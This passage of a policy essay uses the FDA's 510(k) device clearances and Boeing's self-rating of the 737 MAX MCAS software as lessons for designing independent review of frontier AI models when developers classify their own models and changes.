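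A deeper weakness is that the older device may never have had a full review either. Each new device can also differ slightly from the last, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* links these accumulated changes to the failure of metal-on-metal hip implants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced how later meshes depended on earlier ones and found eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. For eight of these, the public record contained no evidence, and for the other three it mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results. Dhawan and colleagues report that 97% of the meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 went back to six devices from before 1976, when the law did not require the FDA to review devices.

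A recalled device can still serve as a predicate for new ones. A later review of the research, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, reports that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate under an ongoing recall. Devices with recalled predicates were also more likely to be recalled. Even if an AI screen compared new models only with fully reviewed ones, it would need a rule that the 510(k) route lacks, requiring developers to stop using a model for comparison once somebody finds a serious danger in it.

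A device with no predicate needs full approval by default, but since 1997 its manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to put it in a lower risk class. If the FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for others. A simple product therefore doesn't have to go through a clinical trial just because it is new. A similar process could help the developer of an unusual but weak AI model.

### How Boeing kept MCAS small

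The 737 MAX was also judged mainly by its differences from an older product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified the 737 in 1967. When a manufacturer updates an approved aircraft, the FAA concentrates on the parts that have changed and whatever they affect. The MAX had larger engines further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

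The FAA doesn't have the staff to check a whole airliner, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the work on its behalf. The Government Accountability Office has reported that people outside the agency do more than 90% of certification work. The FAA can keep approval of the new and risky parts for itself, but it relies largely on the manufacturer to identify them.

Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee describes the minutes of a 2013 meeting, at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.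 A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

Boeing also rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The lower rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, whereas a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one failure could cause a crash. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when the usual assumption was about four, and had considered the result catastrophic. According to the House report, four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of this test and none told the FAA.

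During flight testing, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and made the system work at low speeds too. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Different FAA staff had seen different pieces of information, and the panel thought it was hard for any of them to recognise what the whole system could do. The panel also found that the safety analyses had not kept up with the changes.

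Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. All 346 people on board died.

Once the aircraft was in service, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to ground it. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let airlines keep flying while Boeing changed the software. China grounded its MAX aircraft the day after the second crash, and European authorities followed a day later, without waiting for proof of a fault. The FAA said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding the MAX. It grounded the aircraft only on 13 March, when new evidence linked the two accidents.

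The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can manoeuvre an aircraft without a pilot's command. Manufacturers that don't can face civil penalties. The FAA must itself check the assumptions about how people will respond before it lets a company approve a critical design feature. It must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law protects them from interference by their managers. This protection mattered because 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey had felt undue pressure, according to the House report.

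### Who reads the claim

Aviation law already put the burden on Boeing to prove that the MAX met the safety rules. But Boeing had hardly anyone to persuade about whether MCAS needed closer examination, because it supplied the rating itself and its own employees could accept the supporting work. An applicant has a burden of persuasion only if someone independent reads its case and can reject it.

| Screen | Who must show what | Share that gets full review | What is known about misses |
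|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | Agency must ask for more information, but need not prove harm | 2.1% in fiscal 2025 | Disputed; some harmful deals fall below the reporting threshold |
| EU mergers | Commission must have "serious doubts" | 0.8% in 2024 | Similar gap for young firms with little turnover |
| California projects | Opponents must support a fair argument that harm is possible | About 6% of housing projects in one survey | Nobody routinely checks |
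| Federal projects | Challengers must show that skipping full review was unreasonable | Under 1% | The Macondo well |
| 510(k) devices | Manufacturer must show similarity to an older device | About 1% of devices took the full route | 0.9% had a most serious recall within nine years, for any reason |
| 737 MAX software | Boeing rated the danger itself | The FAA gave MCAS no full review as one system | Two crashes |

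These screens all send far fewer than half their cases to full review, whereas about half the models went to full review in the hypothetical year of 210 models when the developer bore the burden. That is partly because these screens handle many routine cases, while an AI screen would see only models above a threshold. But their rates are mostly within a few percentage points of each other, even though the applicant bears the burden under 510(k) and opponents or officials bear it in most of the others. What the applicant has to show, which categories are exempt and how many reviewers there are may matter as much as who bears the burden.

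Los Angeles had also tried to classify its own decision after the lawsuit began. Each of the eight council members who had voted for the wells signed a statement, using the statute's wording, that the project was not one that might have a significant effect. The California Supreme Court gave the council's later resolution no weight because the law required a written finding before the approval. Critics can check a finding written in advance, though it may still be wrong.

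Developers of frontier models mostly classify their own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with Astra. They don't always choose the convenient classification, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating. But a company under pressure to release could describe Heron as Boeing described MCAS, presenting a new capability as an improvement to an old one. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider that wants to escape the presumption of systemic risk has to convince the Commission.

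Developers have to classify some changes to their models themselves, because they make changes often and no regulator could examine every one. American companies likewise decide for themselves whether a merger is large enough to report. An AI regulator can check a sample, but if a developer labels 50 changes in a year as minor and one label is wrong, an audit of 10 chosen at random has a 20% chance of including it. Checking every change that involves biology or hacking would work better, provided the developer has to list what each change does and not just its name.

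Any developer that wants to skip full review for a major new model should have to make its case to an official who does not work for it. The official needs to see the whole model, including changes made after the first tests, and must be free to refuse. According to the House report, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so the official also needs some protection from the regulator's senior staff. The developer's case must address whether the model is dangerous. FDA reviewers read 510(k) files and sometimes reject them, but they check whether a device resembles an older one, which a manufacturer can prove without anyone having shown that either device is safe.
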